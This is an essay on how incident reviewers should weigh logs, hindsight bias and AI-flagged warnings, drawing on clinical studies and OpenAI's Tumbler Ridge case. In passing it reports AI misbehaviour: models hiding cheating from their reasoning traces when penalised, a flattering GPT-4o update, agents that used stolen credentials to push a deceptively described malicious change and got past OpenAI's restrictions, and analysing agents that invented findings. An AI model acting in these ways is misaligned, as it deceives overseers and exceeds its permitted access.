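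Some reasons for overriding an alert describe what the person plans to do next. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), an alert recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. It fired 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 742 times. In 661 of those overrides (89%), the reason they chose was something they planned to do, such as repeating the measurement, reviewing the patient's chart or talking to the patient. The alert's log cannot show whether they did it.

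A reviewer can easily check a doctor's promise to repeat a measurement by looking for a second measurement in the patient's record. If there is none in case after case, the promise was probably just a convenient way to close the alert. The doctors' free-text comments suggest other motives. Some thought another doctor was responsible, some disagreed with the recommendation, and some found that the alert disrupted their work. A reviewer who counted only the menu answers would miss these motives, each of which calls for a different correction.

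Blank reasons are easy to count, but finding out how often a plausible reason is false requires comparing it with another source. A hospital could ask a random sample of 100 users why they rejected an alert, on the day they did so and before anyone knows how the patient fared. If 30 give a reason that contradicts the one in the log, roughly 30% of the logged reasons are unreliable, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. At three minutes each, the interviews would take five hours, which is little time compared with a formal review that accepts every logged reason without checking it.

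AI agents also give reasons for what they do, and these reasons have a similar weakness. Ezell and colleagues cite research that found penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. A reasoning trace with no sign of misconduct is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems, and reviewers should ask whether the developer used the traces in training.

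### Whether anyone can reproduce the output

Saving an AI system's output does not mean it can be produced again. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026), which compared ChatGPT with intensive care specialists, is a good example of careful record-keeping. For each case, its researchers saved the whole conversation as a PDF, kept the original in ChatGPT's archive, and copied the response into a text file with the date, time and model details. For each session, they also took a screenshot showing the model's name and the clock.

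Another researcher can use these records to verify what ChatGPT answered, but may not be able to get the same answer again. The developer can change or withdraw the model, and the name on the screen may not identify the exact version. A hospital that uses a hosted model has the same problem unless its contract gives it access to old versions.

The model's standing instructions, or system prompt, also matter. Ezell and colleagues describe a May 2025 change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot that led it to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A reviewer who reran one of those conversations with the earlier prompt would probably not see the problem. In another of their examples, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause it. Even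 complete conversation logs would not have revealed the role of those training changes.

Chance also plays a part, because many language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model, given exactly the same input, raises a warning 30% of the time. A reviewer who reruns it once has a 70% chance of getting no warning and might conclude that the log is false. If he reruns it 100 times and gets about 30 warnings, he learns that the log is plausible and that the warning was partly luck. That should affect how he judges the system, which would have missed the same danger on most attempts. It matters less for judging the person, who did receive a warning and could not know that most attempts would have produced none.

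### Records that nobody can read in full

A log can pass all these tests and still be too long for people to read. Most transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which they describe as often unreliable. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were also hard to check.

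The investigators found some of the errors. For one early chart, an agent missed a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another agent reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect there are other errors they did not catch.

The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The agent analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another agent review the case, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because the attacking agent had approval from other agents on the message board.

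GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case in which it lied to them, but they could not rule it out. Using a different developer's model for part of the inquiry would reduce this risk, and so would having people read a random sample of passages in full, including passages the investigating agents had not selected. People alone could not have done the inquiry in the time available. Its findings are still less certain than one might expect from such a large record, and the times of individual actions were reconstructed estimates.

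### Memory, self-interest and the machine's view

The best argument for logs is that without them, reviewers have to rely on people's own accounts, and people forget and have reasons to remember things in their own favour. Bradley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which staff reported errors with surgical instruments at only 2.6% of the rate that observers measured. They also cite research which found that anaesthetists often delayed entries deliberately so they could write a coherent account that would protect them legally.

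In the Tesla case, for example, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre two months after the crash. The technician who helped him later stated under oath that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Records showed that the computer had transmitted data during the visit, and Tesla withdrew the technician's testimony. He may have forgotten. Without the records, nobody would have had much reason to doubt him.

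The opposing argument is that logs record the machine's part in a decision far better than the person's. The full log of the brain scan contains the software's score to two decimal places and the outline it drew, but only a few clicks and six words from the radiologist. If she had also phoned the ward and learned that the patient was alert and talking, the log would not include it. A reviewer comparing the two would find her reasons weak next to the software's precise warning, even if she had the better evidence.

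I think both arguments are right, and that reviewers should treat missing human evidence as missing. The Saudi hospitals had almost 1.6 million overrides with no stated reason. Some were surely careless, but we can't tell which ones from a blank field. When a reviewer finds a blank, they should interview the person and look for traces she left elsewhere, such as phone records, notes or a test she ordered ten minutes later. If nothing turns up, the reviewer should enter "reason unknown" in the timeline.

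## How knowing the outcome changes a reviewer's judgement

A reviewer who writes "reason unknown" in the timeline still has to judge the decision, knowing how it turned out. Psychologists have given people the same case with different endings and found that, on average, they judge a decision more harshly if the case ended badly. Experienced doctors do this too, and telling people to ignore the ending helps very little.

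### Two biases that are easy to confuse

Suppose a bleed had looked about 10% likely when the radiologist in the invented hospital rejected the flag. After the man returns with a bleed, one colleague says anybody could have seen it coming and puts the chance at 30%. The outcome has raised his estimate of how likely the harm looked at the time, which is hindsight bias. Another colleague accepts the 10% but rates the decision lower than she would have if the man had stayed well, which is outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, treat these as two ways an outcome can affect how people judge a decision, and note that in real life they can work together.

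A record showing that only one in ten such flags was a bleed could correct the estimate of the colleague who says 30%, but it wouldn't help the colleague who already accepts 10%.

Hindsight bias also has several parts. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight bias*, reviewed the research on it and proposed three levels, each building on the one before. The Association for Psychological Science's *‘I Knew It All Along…Didn’t I?’* describes them:

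- People misremember what they thought ("I said it would happen").
- They believe that the event was inevitable ("It had to happen").
- They believe that they could have foreseen it themselves.

All of these could affect a review of OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test run continue. An on-call engineer might remember being more worried than he was. A reviewer might think that the agents were bound to break into some company and that she would have stopped the run. The engineer can check his memory against his notes from that night, but no document can show what the reviewer would have done.

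### How an ending changes the evidence

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, reports the experiments that started this research. In *Hindsight bias*, a later introduction to his work, Fischhoff writes that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced the experiments.

Students in Israel read a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as a British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the outcomes, different for each group, as what had really happened. Only one outcome could be true, so three of these groups read a false ending.

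Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with 24 reported outcomes in all. Every time, people who thought an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability than people who had read no ending. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. The largest increase was for a British victory, from 33.8% to 57.2%.

Learning that something had happened about doubled the odds people gave it. A danger that looked 10% likely at the time would therefore look about 18% likely to a reviewer. The effect was stronger for unlikely outcomes, which is a problem for anyone reviewing a rare disaster.

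Another of Fischhoff's results matters more for people who review warnings. He also asked the students to rate the relevance of each fact in the description on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated it 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 for those who read that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those who read no ending. All three groups read the same facts, but the ending changed which ones looked important. In the same way, a reviewer who knows that agents broke into Hugging Face will pick out the message board from everything else that the on-call staff saw in June.

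Fischhoff thought that people fit an outcome into what they already know so naturally that they don't notice any change. They may also reason backward from the outcome and so miss the points where events could have gone another way, much as someone solving a maze from the exit misses the wrong turns. Root-cause analysis works backward by design, so its users are especially prone to this.

Another study, by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, tested people's memory of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't. A witness who tells a reviewer "I had a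 bad feeling about it" may therefore be honestly misremembering.

Across many studies, hindsight bias is modest in size. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of those who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) had earlier analysed 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. That converts to about 0.35 standard deviations, close to the later result. They also found that the effect depends on how familiar people are with the task, and that trivia questions can make it unusually large.

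Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, both came from studies that also looked at symptoms of depression. They don't outweigh the rest of the research, but they are a reason not to assume that every judgement made after the event is badly distorted.

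### Good decisions with bad luck

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey told participants the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the decision was equally good in both versions because the risk was the same.

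Only 20 students took part. Each rated both versions, which probably weakened the effect because many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found that outcomes affect how people judge the quality of a decision (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*).

In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, people were more willing to trust a player's decisions when he won than when he lost, although the winner had made the worse decision. The player drew two cards, and each red card won $20 apiece for him and a partner. He drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck. A red card from the unknown deck is a reason to stay with it and a black card is a reason to switch, so he was right to switch only if he lost the first draw. Among people who read that he won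 both draws, 13 became more willing to let him decide for them and one became less willing. Among those who read that he lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

### Doctors reviewing other doctors

Doctors are a tougher test of this effect than students because they know that sound treatment can end badly. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had harmed a patient. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when the change went the other way. The effect appeared in 15 of the 21 pairs.

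Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019), in *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians’ assessment of care quality*, asked 93 clinicians to rate the care in three cases for an imaginary review meeting. In each case a patient had gone home from hospital, and participants read, at random, that the patient recovered or died soon afterwards. The title refers to hindsight bias, but the clinicians rated care, so their ratings mainly measure outcome bias.

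The clinicians rated the care of a patient with a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died the next day. For a patient with a headache, a bad outcome lowered the rating from adequate to poor. For a patient with chest pain, the outcome made no clear difference. Senior clinicians were as prone to the bias as junior ones.

*Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, from the medical blog St Emlyn's, cautions that the study was small, apparently came from a single centre and was unclear about how it recruited participants. It adds that ratings for every case ranged from very poor to excellent. A single reviewer's rating would therefore be unreliable even if the reviewer didn't know the outcome.

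The most useful study for reviewers is Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, because some of its participants were not told how a case ended. The researchers asked 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, to rate four cases. The table shows the share who called the care adequate in three of those cases. The first column also shows how the researchers had classified the quality of the care beforehand.

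| Case | Good ending | No ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma (below-average care) | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the fourth case, where a patient with a headache received excellent care, knowing the outcome made no significant difference to the doctors' judgement. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the bad outcome was so rare that every doctor recognised it as bad luck. Years of experience again made no difference.

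In the chest pain case, the bias worked in the opposite direction. The care was poor, and most doctors who weren't told the outcome said so, but three times as many called it adequate when they read that the case ended well. Hospitals mainly review cases that end badly, so they rarely encounter this error.

The same doctors also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. In these three cases, those who read a bad ending gave estimates 11 to 18 points higher than those who read no ending, so the same people showed both biases.

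Outcome bias can turn a pass into a fail. Sixty-two supervisors of trainee family doctors in Rotterdam scored the reasoning in six cases (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025, *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*). In each case, the trainee had overlooked a second possible diagnosis, for example by treating a breathless patient for pneumonia without checking for a blood clot in the lung. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The usual pass mark in the Netherlands is 6.

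About 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the trainee's reasoning, and almost none mentioned the outcome, but the supervisors still made more negative comments when the patient came to harm. A reviewer can therefore write only about process and still be influenced by the outcome. Van Sassen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors found twice as many errors in the same diagnostic process when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong. A long list of failures in an incident report may partly reflect how hard the reviewers looked for them.

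### What a logged AI flag adds

When software flags a danger that a person then misses, the log contains a warning that turned out to be correct. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how this affects blame in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality. The brain-bleed results come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

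| What the mock jurors read | Share siding against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist fared nearly 20 points worse with jurors when the AI had correctly flagged the case than when there was no AI. This isn't necessarily bias, because a radiologist who has seen a flag knows more than one who hasn't, and it seems fair to expect her to look harder. But how much harder she should look depends on how often the flags are wrong, and most of the jurors didn't know that. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect."

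The error rate in the table applies to scans that the AI had cleared. For flagged scans, the matching figure is the share of flags that are false alarms, or one minus the positive predictive value. According to Bernstein, people who know that AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. A reviewer should therefore put the system's error rates next to the flag in the timeline, although working out how likely a particular alert was to be correct takes a further calculation.

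Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up that the team published in *Nature Health* in 2026. This time, all 282 participants read that the AI had flagged a bleed and the radiologist had missed it. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, already knowing about the flag. In the other, he interpreted the scan both before and after seeing the flag and found no bleed either time.

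AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (nearly 75%) found that the radiologist had failed in his duty of care after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after a double reading. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11. AJMC adds that the second figure is close to what the team had found when no AI was involved, so the extra reading removed most of the increase in findings against the radiologist associated with AI.

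The radiologist was equally wrong in both versions. But a reading made before the flag appears is evidence that he formed his own opinion, and a hospital can use that evidence only if it logs the reading. In the invented hospital, the radiologist saw an orange icon for the flag before she opened the scan, so her log would show a single reading, however carefully she looked.

A double reading takes time, and the study did not test whether it would help a radiologist when the AI also misses something. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that the penalty for disagreeing with AI discourages radiologists from contradicting it, and that patients then undergo unnecessary tests. The penalty could also make future logs less informative, because a radiologist who agrees with a flag to avoid blame leaves the same entry as one who agrees because she sees a bleed.

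### What these experiments leave out

In all of these studies except the one of Nixon's trips, participants judged short written cases, so the researchers could be sure that only the ending changed. In a real review the facts are incomplete, and a bad outcome can be fair evidence about what the record leaves out. If a reviewer knows only that a doctor ignored an alarm and the patient died, it is reasonable to think worse of the doctor than if the patient had lived. Some of what looks like bias in a real review may therefore be sensible reasoning from limited evidence.

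Real reviewers also have weeks to work, witnesses to interview and colleagues who may object, which could weaken the bias. But they may have met a grieving family or read months of angry press coverage, which could strengthen it. The mock jurors completed a questionnaire, while real jurors hear lawyers for both sides and have to persuade each other. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, so researchers have few real verdicts to compare.

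The size of the effect also depends heavily on the case. Van Sassen and colleagues deliberately wrote ambiguous cases, which leave more room for the outcome to influence the person judging. In the mock-juror studies, the patient came to harm in every version. These studies therefore show that a correct flag increases blame after a bad outcome, but not whether people would also blame a radiologist who rejected the same flag but whose patient was unharmed.

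### What helps

| Remedy | Who tested it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the outcome | Plaum and colleagues | Compared with doctors who read a bad ending, more called the care adequate: by 40 points for abdominal pain, 22 for trauma and 3 for chest pain |
| Tell people to answer as if they did not know the outcome | Fischhoff | The average distortion was 9.2 points instead of 10.8, a difference that could be chance |
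| Ask how other people, who did not know the outcome, would have answered | Fischhoff | The average distortion was 8.7 points, which could also be chance |
| Write detailed feedback, then score the case again | Van Sassen and colleagues | No significant change |
| Give the AI's error rate | Bernstein's team | When the AI had also missed the bleed, verdicts against the radiologist fell from half to a third |

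Opening a review with a reminder about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest, as it does very little to reduce the bias. After their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight participants whether the outcome should count in judging a decision. Seven said it shouldn't, but they had still given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well. Four of the eight were sure they had not been influenced, yet their average bias was 0.71 points on the seven-point scale, about the same as for the whole group. Eight people are too few to prove much, but the result agrees with Fischhoff's.

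Hiding the outcome works much better, but it is hard to arrange because reviewers usually learn the outcome first. Courts have the same difficulty. In many countries, they must judge a defendant only on what he could reasonably have known at the time, but to award damages they have to hear about the harm.

A review team can still consult people who don't know the outcome. OpenAI could give the alert and the responders' notes from 27 June to security engineers who have not followed the case, and ask what they would have done. It would have to remove names and dates, because the attack was widely reported. It should also include similar alerts that led to no incident, since an engineer who receives a single old alert will guess that it ended badly. If 80% of a 20-person panel gave the same answer, the margin of error would be about 18 points, so a panel of that size could settle only clear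 cases.

Whoever prepares the file for such a panel knows the outcome and may select the facts that now look relevant. The file should therefore contain everything that was on the responders' screens, including what now looks irrelevant.

Considering alternatives is easier to build into an ordinary review. Roese and Vohs conclude that encouraging people to think of other causal explanations for an outcome can reduce hindsight bias. The timeline's column for competing explanations serves a similar purpose if reviewers fill it in before they discuss causes. It is unclear how much this helps a team that has already spent weeks on one explanation.

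Roese and Vohs also warn that new ways of visualising data may make the bias worse. This is a reason to be careful with animated reconstructions, such as the video of the Tesla crash in Florida. A reconstruction shows the events that led to the harm in order and at a watchable speed, which can make the outcome look obvious.

Plaum and colleagues propose that hospitals choose cases for review regardless of outcome. This would reveal poor decisions that ended well and show reviewers how often a decision they now condemn is routine, though it wouldn't make anyone less biased about a particular case.

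### Whether "hindsight" excuses too much

Some safety researchers conclude that reviewers should judge an action from the viewpoint of someone in the situation. *Hindsight Bias*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error* by David Woods, Sidney Dekker, Richard Cook and colleagues, reports that investigators of large, complex systems typically attribute more than 70% of critical incidents to human error. Woods and colleagues suspect that this figure partly reflects how people investigate. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes them as writing that knowledge of the outcome "trivializes the situation confronting the practitioners and makes the correct choice seem crystal clear."

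The alternative, which Dekker also recommends in his handbook, is to reconstruct what people could see, what they were trying to do and what else needed their attention, until their decision makes sense. To OpenAI's responders on 27 June, for example, signs of hacking during a hacking test could easily have looked like the test working as intended. This approach is useful in practice because, if the decision made sense to capable people, their successors will probably decide the same way, and replacing them won't prevent the next incident.

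But an institution can misuse this argument to excuse a bad decision. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that built its boosters advised against launching in the cold because rubber seals might fail. Managers overruled them, a seal failed and seven astronauts died. The engineers had identified the danger before the launch, so a reviewer doesn't need hindsight to recognise it. Pressure from their customer may help explain why the decision made sense to the managers, but it doesn't make the decision a good one.

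Baron and Hershey give some support to this objection. They accept that a bad outcome is reasonable initial evidence of a bad decision when people know little else, and that it is more useful evidence when the decision-makers have a motive to mislead others about what they knew. Outsiders who have only OpenAI's own account of how its staff handled the June alert are in this position, so they have reason to be less generous than they would be with a complete and independent record.

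Removing the bias also doesn't always favour the person under review. In the Rotterdam study, every trainee had failed to check for a second diagnosis, so it is just as possible that the scores were too high after a good outcome as that they were too low after a bad one.

The objection depends on which institutions were "plainly told", and people usually decide that afterwards. As Wohlstetter wrote, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Reviewers can reduce this problem by relying on facts fixed before the outcome, such as whether the message named the danger, whether it reached somebody with the power to act, and whether anyone at the time treated it as urgent.

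By these standards, Knight's 97 emails are weak evidence that the firm was clearly warned, because their wording was obscure and nobody was expected to read them. The test-data loss of October 2011 is stronger evidence, because it had shown Knight that erroneous orders could reach the market. OpenAI's responders knew by 5 July that agents had taken over part of its internal infrastructure. That alone showed the company that its agents could get past its restrictions, even without the attack on Hugging Face. Hindsight could still distort a reviewer's view of how likely the agents were to do so again after the repairs.

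A reviewer can also excuse a person and blame the institution. At Knight, for example, the staff had no duty to review the emails, and somebody was responsible for that. Fischhoff thought it unfair and self-defeating to condemn people for errors in fallible systems "without admitting to that fallibility and doing something to improve the system." An institution that uses his research in its defence should also be able to show what it has changed.

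## Testing whether a warning deserved action at the time

A sensible person with the power to act might receive a warning about the right danger and still set it aside, because most warnings like it aren't followed by an incident. To judge that decision, reviewers need to know what happened after other warnings of the same kind.

### The same detector from two sides

Suppose a system checks 100,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful. Its sensitivity is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 5%.

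| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

A reviewer who goes through the cases in the "Harmful" column finds an earlier flag in 80% of them. After ten such inquiries he will have about eight ignored flags on file and may conclude that the organisation doesn't act on its own alarms.

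The person on duty handles the cases in the "Flagged" row, where only 80 of the 5,075 are harmful, a predictive value of 1.6%. If she handles 20 flags a day, she sees a harmful case about once every three days, along with about 60 harmless ones.

The reviewer should expect those eight flags however well the staff worked, so finding one proves little. Still, harm is roughly 16 times as likely once a flag appears (the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate).

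### When a flag is worth acting on

Whether 1.6% is high enough to act on depends on what acting costs and what it achieves. Let p be the chance of harm given the flag, B the benefit of acting when the case is harmful, and C the cost of acting when it is harmless. Compared with doing nothing, acting is worth on average

p × B − (1 − p) × C.

This is positive when p × B is greater than C − p × C. Moving the last term to the left gives p × (B + C) > C, so the rule is to act when

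p > C / (B + C).

If B is 100 times C, the threshold is 1/101, or 1.0%. The flag's probability of being correct was above that, so ignoring it was wrong. If B is only 20 times C, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, and ignoring the flag was defensible. The verdict changes where B is about 62 times C, because there are about 62 false alerts for each true one. Reviewers therefore only have to agree whether stopping one harm is worth more than about 62 needless interventions, which they can do without exact values for B and C.

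This rule is easy to misapply because B is the benefit of acting, which can be much smaller than the harm itself. If an intervention works only one time in four, a harm worth 100C gives a B of about 25C. The threshold is then 3.8%, and the flag no longer justifies the intervention.

The chance p has to reflect everything the decision-maker knew, which is often more than the fact that a case was flagged. Suppose a trained reader checks all 5,075 flagged cases and sends a manager 60 of the harmful ones and 100 of the harmless ones. Of those 160 cases, 37.5% are harmful. A manager who dismisses one of them can't defend the decision by pointing out that only 1.6% of all flagged cases are harmful.

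Each possible action also has its own threshold. Reading a file again takes little effort and may be worth doing at a probability of 0.1%, while sending the police to somebody's home needs a much higher probability. C can grow with the number of interventions. A police force that gets five reports a week can follow up each of them, but if it gets 500, the time it spends on false reports is no longer available for true ones.

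### How to run the test

1. The reviewers describe the signal as the decision-maker received it, including the software version, the range of scores and any checks it had already passed.
2. They draw comparison cases at random from the same period, with the same flag and no known harm. They also count how many such cases there were in total. If they put one harmful case among 39 harmless ones, that ratio is their own choice and can't serve as the predictive value.
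3. They remove names, dates and anything learned later, shuffle the files, and give them to raters who don't know which case ended badly. Hiding the outcome works much better than asking raters to ignore it.
4. The raters apply the rule that was in force at the time to every file and write down whether it required action.
5. The reviewers then judge separately whether the rule was sound, using the threshold above and what its writers could have known.

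If the raters would have acted on the harmful case and only one of the 39 others, the harmful case stood out, and the person who set it aside probably broke the rule. If they would have acted on the harmful case and 29 of the others, following the rule would have meant about 3,700 needless interventions among the 4,995 false alerts. Probably nobody was following it, and it would be unfair to single out one decision. If they would not have acted on the harmful case, the decision to set it aside followed the rule, and any fault lies with whoever wrote the rule.

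A rate of one in 39 suggests about 130 needless interventions, but with so few files the true number could be anywhere from close to zero to about 670. "No known harm" also doesn't mean there was nothing to warn about, because an early intervention may have prevented some harms and nobody may have connected others with the flag.

### What happened before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Six of the victims were at the secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

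The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relies on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes how OpenAI handled Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. Over several days she had described scenarios of gun violence, and an automated system flagged her posts. About a dozen employees discussed them. Some thought the posts could point to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided not to.

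Unlike the staff at Knight Capital, these employees read the signal and argued about what it meant, so a reviewer can start by evaluating their decision.

OpenAI's stated test for going to the police was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company's vice-president of global policy wrote that staff "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). That is a different test, because somebody can be a risk without having described a plan. Scenarios of gun violence might well meet the first test but not the second. It is unclear which one OpenAI's staff applied in June 2025.

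The employees who wanted to call the police may have believed that the account met the threshold or that the threshold was wrong. Their disagreement shows that the case was not routine, but it doesn't show that anyone broke the rule.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports another explanation from people suing OpenAI. They allege that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If it were true, the wording of the threshold would matter much less, because the threshold would not have decided the case.

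Raters would need the conversations to test the decision against the rule. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September, has asked for them to be published, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI wants the court to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed. The company argues that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games. A court could respect the users' privacy and still allow the test by giving a few raters access to the sealed chats, along with anonymised chats from other accounts that staff had debated.

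### Whether OpenAI's rule was sound

The word "imminent" sets a condition about time, so a user who seems very likely to attack a school next year would not meet it. A fair reviewer can't use the eight months between the ban and the shooting as evidence that the danger was not imminent in June, because nobody at OpenAI knew about that gap then, and the banned user might have acted within a week.

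"Credible" doesn't specify a probability. If managers took it to mean "more likely than not", they were using a threshold of 50%, which is right only if B equals C, meaning that a needless police visit does as much harm as a justified one prevents. Even a threshold of 10% implies that B is only nine times C. With eight lives at stake, ratios this low make sense only if the police could rarely stop an attack they had been warned about.

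A false report can harm people. 444.hu's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unwarranted police involvement could cause them and their families. People also write about shootings because they are working on a novel, are following the news or are frightened.

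It is harder to say how much a report would have achieved. 444.hu also reports that the police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it. A report from OpenAI might have added little, or the violent scenarios OpenAI knew about might have made what the police knew, including the guns, more alarming. British Columbia claims that the shooting could have been prevented if OpenAI had followed its reviewers' advice, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Testing that claim would require the police's records as well as OpenAI's.

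The Canadian minister, Evan Solomon, objected to the arrangement itself. AsiaOne's *Canadian officials express disappointment to OpenAI representatives in wake of school shooting* quotes what he said after meeting the company in February: "Internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake." His criticism of the rule could be right even if every employee applied it correctly.

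OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary wrote that they now allow for a user who doesn't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that if the company discovered the account today, it would refer it to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) includes the same allowance but keeps the words "imminent and credible". Staff therefore seem to interpret the phrase more broadly than before, but outsiders can't easily tell how much more broadly.

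The promise that OpenAI "would refer" the account tests the new criteria on a single case, and the people who applied them knew how it ended. A rule that sent every flagged account to the police would pass the same test. A useful test would apply the new criteria to all the accounts that reached human review in June 2025, with the outcomes hidden, and report how many OpenAI would now refer.

O'Leary wrote in her letter of 26 February that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", which was probably before the shooting. She did not say when the new criteria took effect. If they took effect before 10 February, a reviewer should ask whether anyone applied them to accounts that OpenAI had already banned, since doing so might have found this account in time.

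### The ban and the second account

Banning the account but not reporting it was consistent, because a needless ban does far less harm than a needless police visit and so has a lower threshold. But when the user is dangerous, a ban also has a hidden drawback, because the company can no longer see what she writes.

Van Rootselaar used a second account that OpenAI's system for detecting returning banned users missed. According to O'Leary, the company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police.

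This account could matter more than the first, because it may contain conversations from closer to the attack. OpenAI's letter does not include when she opened the account or whether any of its contents triggered a flag. If a system flagged the account in January and someone dismissed the flag, that flag would be a separate candidate warning and would strengthen the case for calling the danger imminent. If the system flagged nothing, no employee had a decision to make, and the problem was that the system was not sensitive enough.

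### The missing numbers

OpenAI publishes some figures, but not the ones this test needs. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. For the first half of 2026, *Trust & transparency*, published by OpenAI, lists 28 emergency government requests for data and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material. It does not list how many accounts were flagged for violence or how many users were referred to the police.

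A first "Community Safety Report" is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*. If it covers only those months, it will show how the new rule works but not how unusual this account looked in June 2025.

| Missing number | What it would help a reviewer judge |
|---|---|
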